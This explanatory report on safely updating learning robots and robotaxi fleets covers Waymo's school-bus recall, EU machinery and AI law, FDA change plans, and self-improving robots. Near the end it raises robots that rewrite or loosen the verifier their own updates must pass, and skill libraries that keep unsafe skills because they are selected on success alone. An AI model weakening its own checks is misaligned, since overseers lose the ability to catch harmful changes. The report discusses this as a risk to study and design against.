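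Amazon has also run such comparisons on working robots. In *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), six variants each handled a small percentage of the fleet's packages. *Stow* (2025) describes a trial of a robot that puts items into fabric storage pods, run at a single station. The software assigned pods at random to the old method or the new one, and the new one stowed 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for the old one. Testing both methods at one station removes differences between machines, but the result covers only one machine.

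### What a rollback leaves behind

Returning to the old version may require more than restoring its weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a deployed model depends on and rolling it all back together. On a robot, this includes the controller settings and the units the policy uses for its movements. If the old weights run with the new units, a small correction could become a large swing. *Physical AI* therefore has each robot pass a calibration check and a physical test before it returns to work, and notes that some firmware cannot be rolled back.

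Even a well-prepared rollback can fail. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which a new skill drifted after activation, and the rest need another remedy. Some Tesla owners lost the beta software entirely after having problems with version 10.3.

Rolling back a robot's software can't heal an injury or repair a broken glass. *Physical AI* gives the example of a spilled sample, which stays lost whatever software the robot runs afterwards. The robot has to check before it does anything that can't be reversed, such as mixing chemicals.

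The surroundings may also have changed since the old version last ran. Suppose an update teaches a warehouse robot to give way at crossings, and within a month the staff stop looking before they step out. If a fault elsewhere in the update forces a rollback, the robot stops giving way while people still expect it to, so the old version is more dangerous than when it passed its tests.

Rolling back a robot that learns poses a further problem, because recordings of the bad version's behaviour remain in the training data after the earlier weights are restored. If some of the bad movements earned a high reward, the next round of training may bring them back. The operator has to tag every recording with the version that produced it, then remove or relabel the suspect ones.

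When no earlier version is known to be free of the fault, the operator can take the robots out of service. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox paused all its driverless cars while it wrote and tested a fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*. Such a pause works for taxis, but a hospital or a person who depends on a care robot would need a substitute.

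### When each version lasts only minutes

Tesla's drivers used version 10.3 for a night and a morning before the company reacted. In the AgiBot loop, where new weights reach robots in about a minute, a version may be replaced before anyone notices its faults. If 16 robots change version every five minutes, each version gets 1.3 robot-hours of use, which gives a 0.13% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 1,000 robot-hours. For a 95% chance, all 16 robots would have to keep one version for about eight days.

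Rapid change also makes it hard to know which update to undo. A fault that appears at noon may have entered the policy at ten o'clock, dozens of versions earlier, and the operator has no tested version to return to. By keeping a few robots on a frozen policy for comparison, the operator could at least tell whether the learning robots had become worse, but not which update was responsible.

A more practical solution is to update the central learner more often than the fleet. The learner can change its own copy of the policy every few minutes and test it on robots at a supervised site, while the rest of the fleet receives one selected version every week or month, in stages. Robots outside the site can still send in their experience, but it will show the mistakes of an older policy, so learning will probably be slower. That delay is worth accepting for robots that work near the public.

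### First groups and new skills

The first group tests only the skills its robots happen to use. Suppose a fault affects one in 100 uses of a skill, and each of 50 robots uses that skill once a week. The operator needs about 300 uses, or six weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The same robots may complete thousands of other jobs in that time. When skills are open-ended, the operator should therefore count uses of each skill as well as hours at each stage. A skill that the first group never used should stay switched off elsewhere or run under supervision.

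Robots that learn from their own customers also become less alike. If one customer has taught a robot to carry hot pans, and the first group of robots to get an update works in homes where nobody cooks, a clean result from that group is weak evidence that the update is safe for the robot carrying pans. Packaging skills as separate versions, as Qin and colleagues do, lets an operator withdraw one skill without removing the others. But a skill that a customer taught the robot after the update may depend on the new policy, and rolling the policy back could leave the robot with instructions it can no longer carry out safely.

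## A software fix that did not stop robotaxis passing school buses

After updating its whole fleet, a maker still has to find out whether the update works. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing software meant to stop its robotaxis from passing stopped school buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations into January. A year after the fix, the federal regulator NHTSA was still asking whether it was adequate.

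All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. The rule protects children who may be crossing the road in front of the bus.

### A car that moved to get out of the way

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The features had not caused this before the update, so testing only the features or only the prediction method could have missed the defect.

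On 22 September a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, passing children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal inquiry on 17 October, relies on a media report of this one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought earlier cases were likely.

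Waymo's engineers were by then investigating a rise in such events, and they identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo released it in stages from 5 November and updated the last affected car on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

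### Violations the fix did not explain

Austin's school district found its own cases only when the news from Atlanta led it to review its bus video. No bus driver had reported one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The video showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

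Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect, none earlier than 25 September. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven violations there had some other cause. The dates also suggest other causes. Austin's count starts in August, before most cars had the new version, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May. The fix could have worked as designed without correcting any of these other failures.

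Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This was the first complaint that the fix had failed, but all five violations may have involved cars still running the old software, because the last of the 19 filmed violations happened on 14 November, three days before the last car got the fix.

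That excuse doesn't apply to the later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

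Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, while this was happening. NHTSA had prompted the recall on 24 November, when Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. The recall added nothing new to the cars because its remedy was the November software.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

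At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

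Four human drivers had already passed the school bus, and another passed it after the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB was still investigating and gave no reason for the wrong answer.

The November fix dealt with a car that stops and then moves off on its own calculation. In this case the car stopped, waited and asked, and a person released it. To see how a change to the software can miss such a failure, write p for the share of bus encounters in which the car wrongly drives on by itself, a for the share in which it asks for help, and h for the share of those answers that wrongly send it on. Then

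share of buses passed = p + a · h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars meet 10,000 stopped buses. They pass 20 without requesting help. They request help 500 times and are wrongly told to go in 1% of the answers, so they pass another 5, for a total of 25. A perfect software fix would remove the 20 and leave 5. If the fix works by making the cars less confident, so that they request help twice as often, it would leave 10.

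Simulating the software alone would not reveal those last cases. An operator would have to measure h separately, for example by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the helpers' ordinary work. A wrong "yes" to the car's question causes a short delay, while a wrong "no" sends the car past children, so the operator could reasonably require a second person or the car's own sensors to agree before a "no" counts.

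NHTSA had seen that the helpers mattered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, the agency defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation. It asked what part remote assistance played around school buses and by what criteria a helper could let a car proceed. The recall filed a week later described a software defect and a software remedy and did not mention helpers. The number of other violations that involved a helper is not public.

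### Did the fix help at all?

Waymo replied to the January reports that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are consistent with that claim but are only weak evidence for it. The district filmed 19 violations in the 12½ weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. In the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January there were five. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate was one per school week. If the fix had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 28% chance of seeing five or fewer violations. The number of Waymos in the city may also have changed.

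In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This may partly reflect timing, since the defective version had been in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was far longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential and that a query is not a finding.

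Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than a claim of "material improvement". At the winter's rate of about one violation per school week in Austin alone, some twenty school weeks without a citation would be very unlikely by chance. Something probably did change, but Waymo's statement does not identify whether it was later software, new instructions to the helpers, different routes, or something else. Cars may also have passed buses without being cited, because a citation needs a camera and a police officer who reviews the film. The first event in Waymo's own chronology, which its field monitoring caught, never led to a citation.

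NHTSA is reviewing a software remedy from November 2025, and a year later the fleet will have moved on to newer versions. Waymo said it would answer the agency's questions and that it supports further discussion of recall procedures for self-driving software, which can be updated over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

### Failures per bus

Most of this uncertainty comes from counting failures without counting how often the vehicles met a stopped school bus. In its December request, NHTSA asked for that count for each vehicle. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave a rough figure of thousands of encounters a week across the country, in a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

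Waymo's cars encounter enough stopped school buses to test a fix quickly and to a demanding standard. If they encounter 3,000 a week, Waymo would need about ten weeks, or 30,000 encounters, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. Two or three failures in that time would be enough to reopen the question of whether the fix works.

The same count would show whether the cars do better than people. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Peña's belief that the November updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers". Austin's schools issued more than 7,000 citations while Waymo received 24, about 0.34% of the total. Waymos did better than average if they made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and worse if they made up less, but nobody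 has published that share.

The district's police instead compared Waymo with the people cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom were not cited again. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". This is a little unfair, since a fleet that drives as much as hundreds of people would collect repeat tickets even if it drove better than each of them. But Pickford has a point, because a central learner should be able to correct every car after one ticket, and in Austin it had not done so after two dozen.

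### Who was watching, and by what standard

Waymo's monitoring found the problem before NHTSA opened its inquiry or soon after. But a company's own logs have the same gaps as its cars' perception. If the software and the helper both take a bus's signals to be off, the log may record an ordinary drive past a parked bus. A camera on the bus doesn't depend on either of them. Austin has such cameras on all 519 of its school buses. A contractor's staff sort the clips, and the school district's police decide which ones show an offence. These cameras, installed to catch human drivers, produced nearly all the public evidence that violations had continued.

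To judge from film whether a fix has worked, someone has to say beforehand what result would count as failure. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to analyse the comparative risk on the day it approved the fix. On 2 December, two weeks after the fix was in every car, the company's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo could then read the same five violations as an improvement while the district read them as a failure, and both did so.

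A usable criterion would have specified the behaviour, the highest acceptable rate per encounter, the number of encounters needed before judging the fix, and what would happen if the cars missed the target. Waymo could still have chosen the human average as its limit, but it would at least have had to defend that choice to the parents before the results came in.

### Do the old miles count?

Waymo answered the complaints by pointing to its overall safety record, in particular twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. It is unclear how much this record proves about the software version now on the road.

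The classic treatment is *Driving to Safety*, a report Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2016, when self-driving fleets were tiny. It applied the acceptance test's formula for failure-free trials to miles of driving. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A hundred test cars running day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

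Waymo now drives two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles take about two years and eight months, though 8.8 billion would still take 84 years. Because reported injuries were 70 times as common as deaths, the formula requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or two weeks of driving.

But the formula assumes a single failure rate across all the miles, and Waymo replaces its driving software every few weeks. The defective version was in wide use for about nine weeks, long enough to drive some 18 million miles. If each version is judged only on its own miles, none will be in use long enough to prove anything about deaths. Counting all earlier miles in full would include 100 million driven before July 2025, which could not have revealed a fault that first appeared in August.

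The sensible answer lies between these, and depends on how much the new version's behaviour differs. Let q be the share of encounters in which the new version would act differently from the old one. Then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q

If the old version passed one stopped bus in 10,000, and the new one would act differently in one encounter in 1,000, the new rate is at most 11 in 10,000. Engineers can then check how many of the differing cases are harmful. To estimate how often the versions differ, they can run the new version on recordings of the old one waiting behind stopped buses and see whether it would have moved off. The August release might have failed such a check before it reached a street. However, the bound applies only to the kinds of scenes that were recorded, and it doesn't account for changes in what the helpers do.

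Miles driven before a software update are therefore reasonable evidence about the parts of driving that the update leaves alone, but poor evidence about the part it was written to change. For example, a low average rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't show whether the cars stop for school buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo went through a similar sequence on freeways in 2026, with more failures and a firmer response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the spring, Waymo said that its cars had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and some had driven between the cones that closed a lane. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes what happened in the autumn.

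| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed roads or lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Freeway limits until the cars had better information on closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway limits, then new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | California ban and a halt to freeway driving in every city |

Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, three of which happened on 9 November. Waymo's responses in April and June addressed what it then thought was the cause, but cars entered closed lanes again after each one. Better information about closures helps only where that information is complete, while keeping cars off freeways altogether doesn't require knowing which lanes are closed.

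Waymo filed the new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November and still had no software remedy at the end of the month. Part of the June remedy had been to let remote helpers do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. After what happened in Austin, Waymo would also need to measure how often those helpers are right.

### Who could stop the cars

On 20 November 2025, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. The district could keep issuing $300 tickets, which come to $7,200 for 24 violations. NHTSA could demand answers, fine Waymo for withholding them, and press for another recall, but it did not order a pause while it investigated.

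Waymo had an argument against withdrawing its cars for eight hours a day. If they injure fewer people than human drivers do, withdrawing them puts passengers into more dangerous cars. But Waymo could have kept running a limited service. It could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops at those hours, or made every car wait behind a stopped bus regardless of what a helper answered, though some trips would have been slower.

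Within days of the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and suspended it. The agency did not need to know why the cars had entered closed lanes to do this. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but would continue testing there with trained staff at the wheel.

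### Robots with no bus cameras

Few robot behaviours are easier to check than stopping for a school bus. The bus is bright yellow, the law says what to do when it stops, and in Austin it carries cameras that can record violations. A home robot that keeps learning new skills has none of these advantages. Its maker can count how often it carries a hot pan past a child only if its software recognises both the pan and the child, and that recognition may be what fails. Few families will want an independent camera in the kitchen to check.

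The maker can still require each new skill to come with a definition of an encounter and of a failure. That will slow the addition of skills, but it gives the remote helpers criteria for their decisions. The worker in Michigan got a yes-or-no question wrong even though it had a correct answer. Without those definitions, a helper deciding whether a robot may continue a task it learned last week may not have a rule to apply.

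## European law on machines whose behaviour evolves

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a learning robot for a European factory or warehouse will have to define the robot's task and the space it may move in, and build it to stay within both. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), imposes this duty. It replaces a 2006 directive that had gaps in its coverage of AI and robotics.

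Some learning machines fall outside the regulation. It exempts motor vehicles, including robotaxis, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also exempts household appliances that other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, and a home robot that loads the dishwasher might count as one.

### When learning needs an outside check

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the six riskiest categories require the involvement of an independent testing organisation called a notified body. Two of these categories concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such a safety system built in, for which the notified body checks only that system. Makers of circular saws can avoid using a notified body by fully applying an approved standard, but the minutes of the European Commission's *10th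 meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that makers of learned safety systems cannot.

A machine needs an outside check by a notified body if a part that protects people can learn. Suppose a warehouse arm has a policy that changes every week, and a conventional scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near. The scanner protects people and cannot learn, so the changing policy does not by itself require the check. If the maker removes the scanner because the policy has learned to slow down near people, the policy now performs a safety function and must be checked. The law therefore favours designs in which a fixed component protects people from a changing policy.

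The regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Union excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions. A frozen policy fits this description badly because, although it can no longer learn, nobody programmed its behaviour.

Intertek (2025) argues that frozen networks count as self-evolving because their behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells safety testing, and this reading would bring it more customers. The argument still has some support in the recitals, because two of the reasons they give for the outside check, the systems' opacity and dependence on data, also apply to a frozen network. But the rules on risk assessment refer to behaviour that evolves after the machine goes on sale, which suggests a narrower meaning.

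The term "self-evolving" is hard to apply to a fleet that learns centrally, because the robots themselves do not learn but their behaviour changes with every update. If the term covered only learning on board, a maker could avoid the third-party check by doing the training off the robot. That would make little sense, since people near the robot would face the same changes.

### A defined task and a defined space

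The regulation's design requirements cover more machines than the outside check does. They apply to any machine with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, even if a conventional scanner provides the protection. The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

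Engineers know how to enforce a movement space, for example with a shield that stops a robot at a line on the floor. A defined task is harder to reconcile with open-ended skills. Defining the task as "moving cartons from shelf A to belt B" may leave the robot little room to learn. If the maker instead defines it as "helping in the warehouse", the requirement restricts very little, because almost anything the robot learns will fit.

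Correcting a robot is easy if that means stopping it or restoring an earlier version, but not if it means removing one unwanted behaviour from the network's weights.

The records are kept so that national authorities can request them to check that a machine complies. The requirement to keep them does not oblige anyone to look for near misses. Makers must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a robot's policy performed a safety function and changed every five minutes, that log would eventually hold about 526,000 versions. An investigator could use it to find out which version was running at the time of an accident, but probably not why that version behaved as it did.

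Makers must also prevent the machine, while it learns, from changing its "settings or rules" in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement could matter more than those above. If a network's weights count as settings or rules, a robot may learn on board only if something reliably blocks dangerous changes. Certified limits on weights do this for very small networks. For larger ones, a maker would probably have to argue that a shield makes the changes harmless.

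### Changes planned in advance

The EU's AI Act has a rule written for systems that go on learning. If a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", its provider must have it assessed again as if it were new. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

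Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the first assessment, so that they can avoid later assessments.

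Even a planned update can make another system work worse. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's program uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first company recalibrates its scores as planned, the alarm program may work worse even though it has not changed. Updating a robot's policy could similarly impair a failure detector that reads the policy's internal signals.

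Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back, and must take measures against any loops that remain. AgiBot's phone-packing robots had such a loop because they imitated their own successes, including any careless movements that nobody noticed. Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit, so the provider must decide what counts as adequate.

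### How the two laws fit together since July 2026

Neither article now applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

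| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

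For up to 18 months, learning machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's short list of requirements and little else that is specific to AI. The later additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, so a rule on feedback loops should return. They must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

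Article 43 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation has a similar exception, because a modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. But its definition is narrower in other ways. The modification must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

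Suppose an update makes a robot arm swing faster near people, and the maker can fix this by retraining the policy. The update makes the robot more dangerous, but it may not count as a substantial modification because it requires no new guard. The Commission can't close this gap with the planned additions, because its new power covers only the annex of safety requirements, not the definition of substantial modification. The maker would still be breaking the safety requirements, but no one would have to reassess the robot before the update was released.

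### The American model for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a medical device maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application. According to the agency's guidance of December 2024, a plan should contain:

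- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making it, covering the data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks, and the way the update reaches users
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a plan to "improve with experience" would not qualify. The device must also keep its intended use.

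A maker can use a plan to release a retrained, frozen model once a year, so having a plan doesn't mean that a device learns continuously. The guidance also allows automatic updates, but the FDA noted in 2019 that the AI devices it had authorized by then typically had algorithms locked before sale.

The FDA reviews and approves the plan before the device goes on sale. Under Europe's Machinery Regulation, by contrast, the manufacturer foresees how the machine's behaviour will change, and a third party has to check this work only if the learned part performs a safety function or the machine falls into another listed category.

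### A better grip, then a step

In one hypothetical case, a legged warehouse robot carries cartons of up to 10 kilograms across a level floor, and its maker expects the fleet to learn better ways of gripping. Before the first sale, the maker writes a plan that allows changes to the grip as long as the gripping force stays below 60 newtons, the arm moves no faster than 1 metre per second, and the robot drops fewer than one carton in 1,000. Each new version must complete 3,000 test lifts without a drop, which shows with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below that limit. At ten seconds a lift, the test takes a little over eight hours.

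The fleet then learns to hold soft cartons by two corners, and the new version passes. The maker foresaw this kind of change, its limits and its hazards, though not this particular grip. The robots still do the same job in the same place. The update would not need a new assessment under either of the two European laws, or under an American-style plan.

Some weeks later, the robots learn to climb a 20-centimetre step to take a shortcut. Climbing is outside the movement space that the maker defined, so the control system should have prevented even the first attempt. It also creates a new hazard, because a robot that can crouch and stop safely on a level floor may tip onto someone if it makes an emergency stop halfway up a step. Allowing the robots to climb would require extra stability measures, which makes it a substantial modification, and whoever makes the change has to carry out a new conformity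 assessment.

Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, as summarised by CERRE, the new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. That works for a machine with separate parts. But in a policy with shared weights, learning to climb may have damaged the grip, so the maker has to repeat the 3,000 lifts or show that the grip has not changed.

The maker could have planned for climbing by testing the robot on steps before the first sale, adding the stability measures then, and keeping the skill switched off until the fleet had learned it well enough. But this means doing most of the safety work for a skill the robot doesn't have yet, and a maker can do that only for a few likely skills, not for those nobody has thought of. If warehouse staff teach the robot to climb, their employer, rather than the maker, may have to arrange the new assessment, which it probably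 won't expect.

### Unfinished guidance and standards

IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that industry representatives worry the unclear categories for self-evolving systems make it hard to choose a safety architecture. Industry also asked to delay the outside assessment of AI safety functions. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed this, arguing that a delay would itself cause uncertainty and probably leave unsafe machines on the market. The July amendments kept the date of 20 January 2027.

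The unions have the better argument on outside assessment, because a maker testing its own machine may overlook a failure in a learned safety function. But industry's complaint that the rules are unclear is fair. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of official guidance in November 2026. None covers AI safety functions, and in October the drafters had not fully agreed on the text for those. The guidance will not be binding.

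The decision to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope was also contentious. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that the proposal came at short notice. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says the effect will depend on what the Commission puts into the new requirements. These will probably not cover every learning robot, because the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product or component already needs outside assessment. If a robot's control policy keeps changing but a conventional scanner provides the safety function, the policy would usually fall outside both the high-risk category and the new requirements.

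Robots that balance also need a technical standard, since cutting their power can make them fall. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was still drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that stay upright only through active control. An agreed standard would help a maker show that its robot is stable when it goes on sale. The maker would still have to work out whether the tests done before sale covered a movement the fleet learned later, such as climbing a step.

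## Robots that add skills and change how they learn

People decide how AgiBot's robots learn by writing the reward, choosing the data and setting the pace of updates. Zhou and colleagues consider robots that change how they learn themselves, for example by choosing their own training data or rewriting the test that their updates must pass. They call the complete form "physical recursive self-improvement". None of the systems they surveyed has shown it, but real robots already do parts of it, and those parts carry some of the dangers.

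### Doing a job and getting better at it

Zhou and colleagues divide a learning robot into a task-execution system and an improvement procedure. The task-execution system consists of the learned models the robot uses to do a job and the harness of memory, skills and code around them. The improvement procedure is everything that changes that system. One stage edits the harness, another trains the models, and a third, the verifier, selects which changes to keep. In a dishwasher robot, a stored plan for stacking bowls is part of the task-execution system, while the program that picks recordings for the next round of training is part of the improvement procedure.

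Levels L0 to L5 classify robots by what they change by themselves and whether those changes also help with other tasks. Two jobs are different tasks if they need different skills, or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table and taking it from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking it from inside a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door.

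| Level | What the robot changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people's help | – |
| L1 | How it does the job | The same task |
| L2 | How it does the job and how it learns | The same task |
| L3 | How it does the job | Other tasks |
| L4 | How it does the job and how it learns | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4, and each revision makes later learning more effective | Other tasks, in independent tests |

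The levels measure autonomy, not ability. AgiBot's phone-packing fleet reached 98.3% but would count as L0, because people labelled every attempt.

To demonstrate L5, an experimenter would start with two identical copies of a robot, with the same experience and learning budget, and train one with the old improvement procedure and the other with the revised one. The second copy would have to score higher across tasks, and every later revision would have to pass the same test. Without the matched start, a better result could come from more experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) requires much the same comparison for the top level of its own four-level scale.

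A robot can be dangerous well below L5. If it makes its own verifier less strict, bad updates get through whether or not it has become a better learner.

### A robot that writes down its repairs

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and four universities in which a coding agent, a language model that writes and debugs software, programs a robot. When a program fails, the agent reads a log of every call to the robot's vision, planning and movement software. In one simulated task, the robot detected a radio on a table but never reached it. The log showed that the program was sending the robot to a spot so close to the table that the collision-avoidance software blocked the move. The agent wrote a routine that tries approaching from several directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

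ASPIRE then stores the repair as a short note on when the problem occurs and what to do about it, sometimes with sample code. Agents working on other tasks read these notes. With notes from 90 short tasks, success on longer tasks that the system had not practised rose from 5% to 31%. On a real two-armed robot, notes from simulation raised success at lifting a can from 13 in 20 attempts to 19, and at opening and pushing a drawer from 0 in 20 to 11. The same robot learned to solve a Rubik's Cube over three sessions, with no change to any network's weights. It failed in the first session, and the time per turn fell from 17 minutes to 3.

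More notes can also make a robot worse. With notes from 50 tasks, the robot succeeded at turning on a stove and placing a coffee pot on it 68% of the time, but with notes from 90 tasks it succeeded 26% of the time. A second agent has to reproduce each repair before ASPIRE stores it, but only once and only on the original task. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that stored skills may later become outdated or misleading.

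*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots programmed by coding agents, reports similar failures in other systems. One system had a routine for reaching into a microwave and extended it to every other appliance. The change passed its check, but the robot then failed 79 times at placing objects on a stove where it had previously succeeded. In another system, a program's success rate fell from 94% to 9% when the camera moved, because the program didn't check where the camera was.

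Retesting old skills helps. RPG, a system that keeps a change only if it passes a suite of practice tasks, improved from 28.6% to 95.0% over 15 rounds, although no comparison run shows how much the suite contributed. But most such suites measure success, and a library that selects skills on success alone will also store unsafe ones. Li and colleagues cite tests in which policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of attempts.

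### Agents that rewrite the training code

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents change how robots learn. The experiment used eight stations, each with a two-armed robot and its own agent. In the first phase, people helped the agents build safety limits, an automatic way to reset the scene, and a program that detects success. The experimenters then locked these parts. In the second phase, the agents could freely rewrite the training code, and they copied successful methods from one another.

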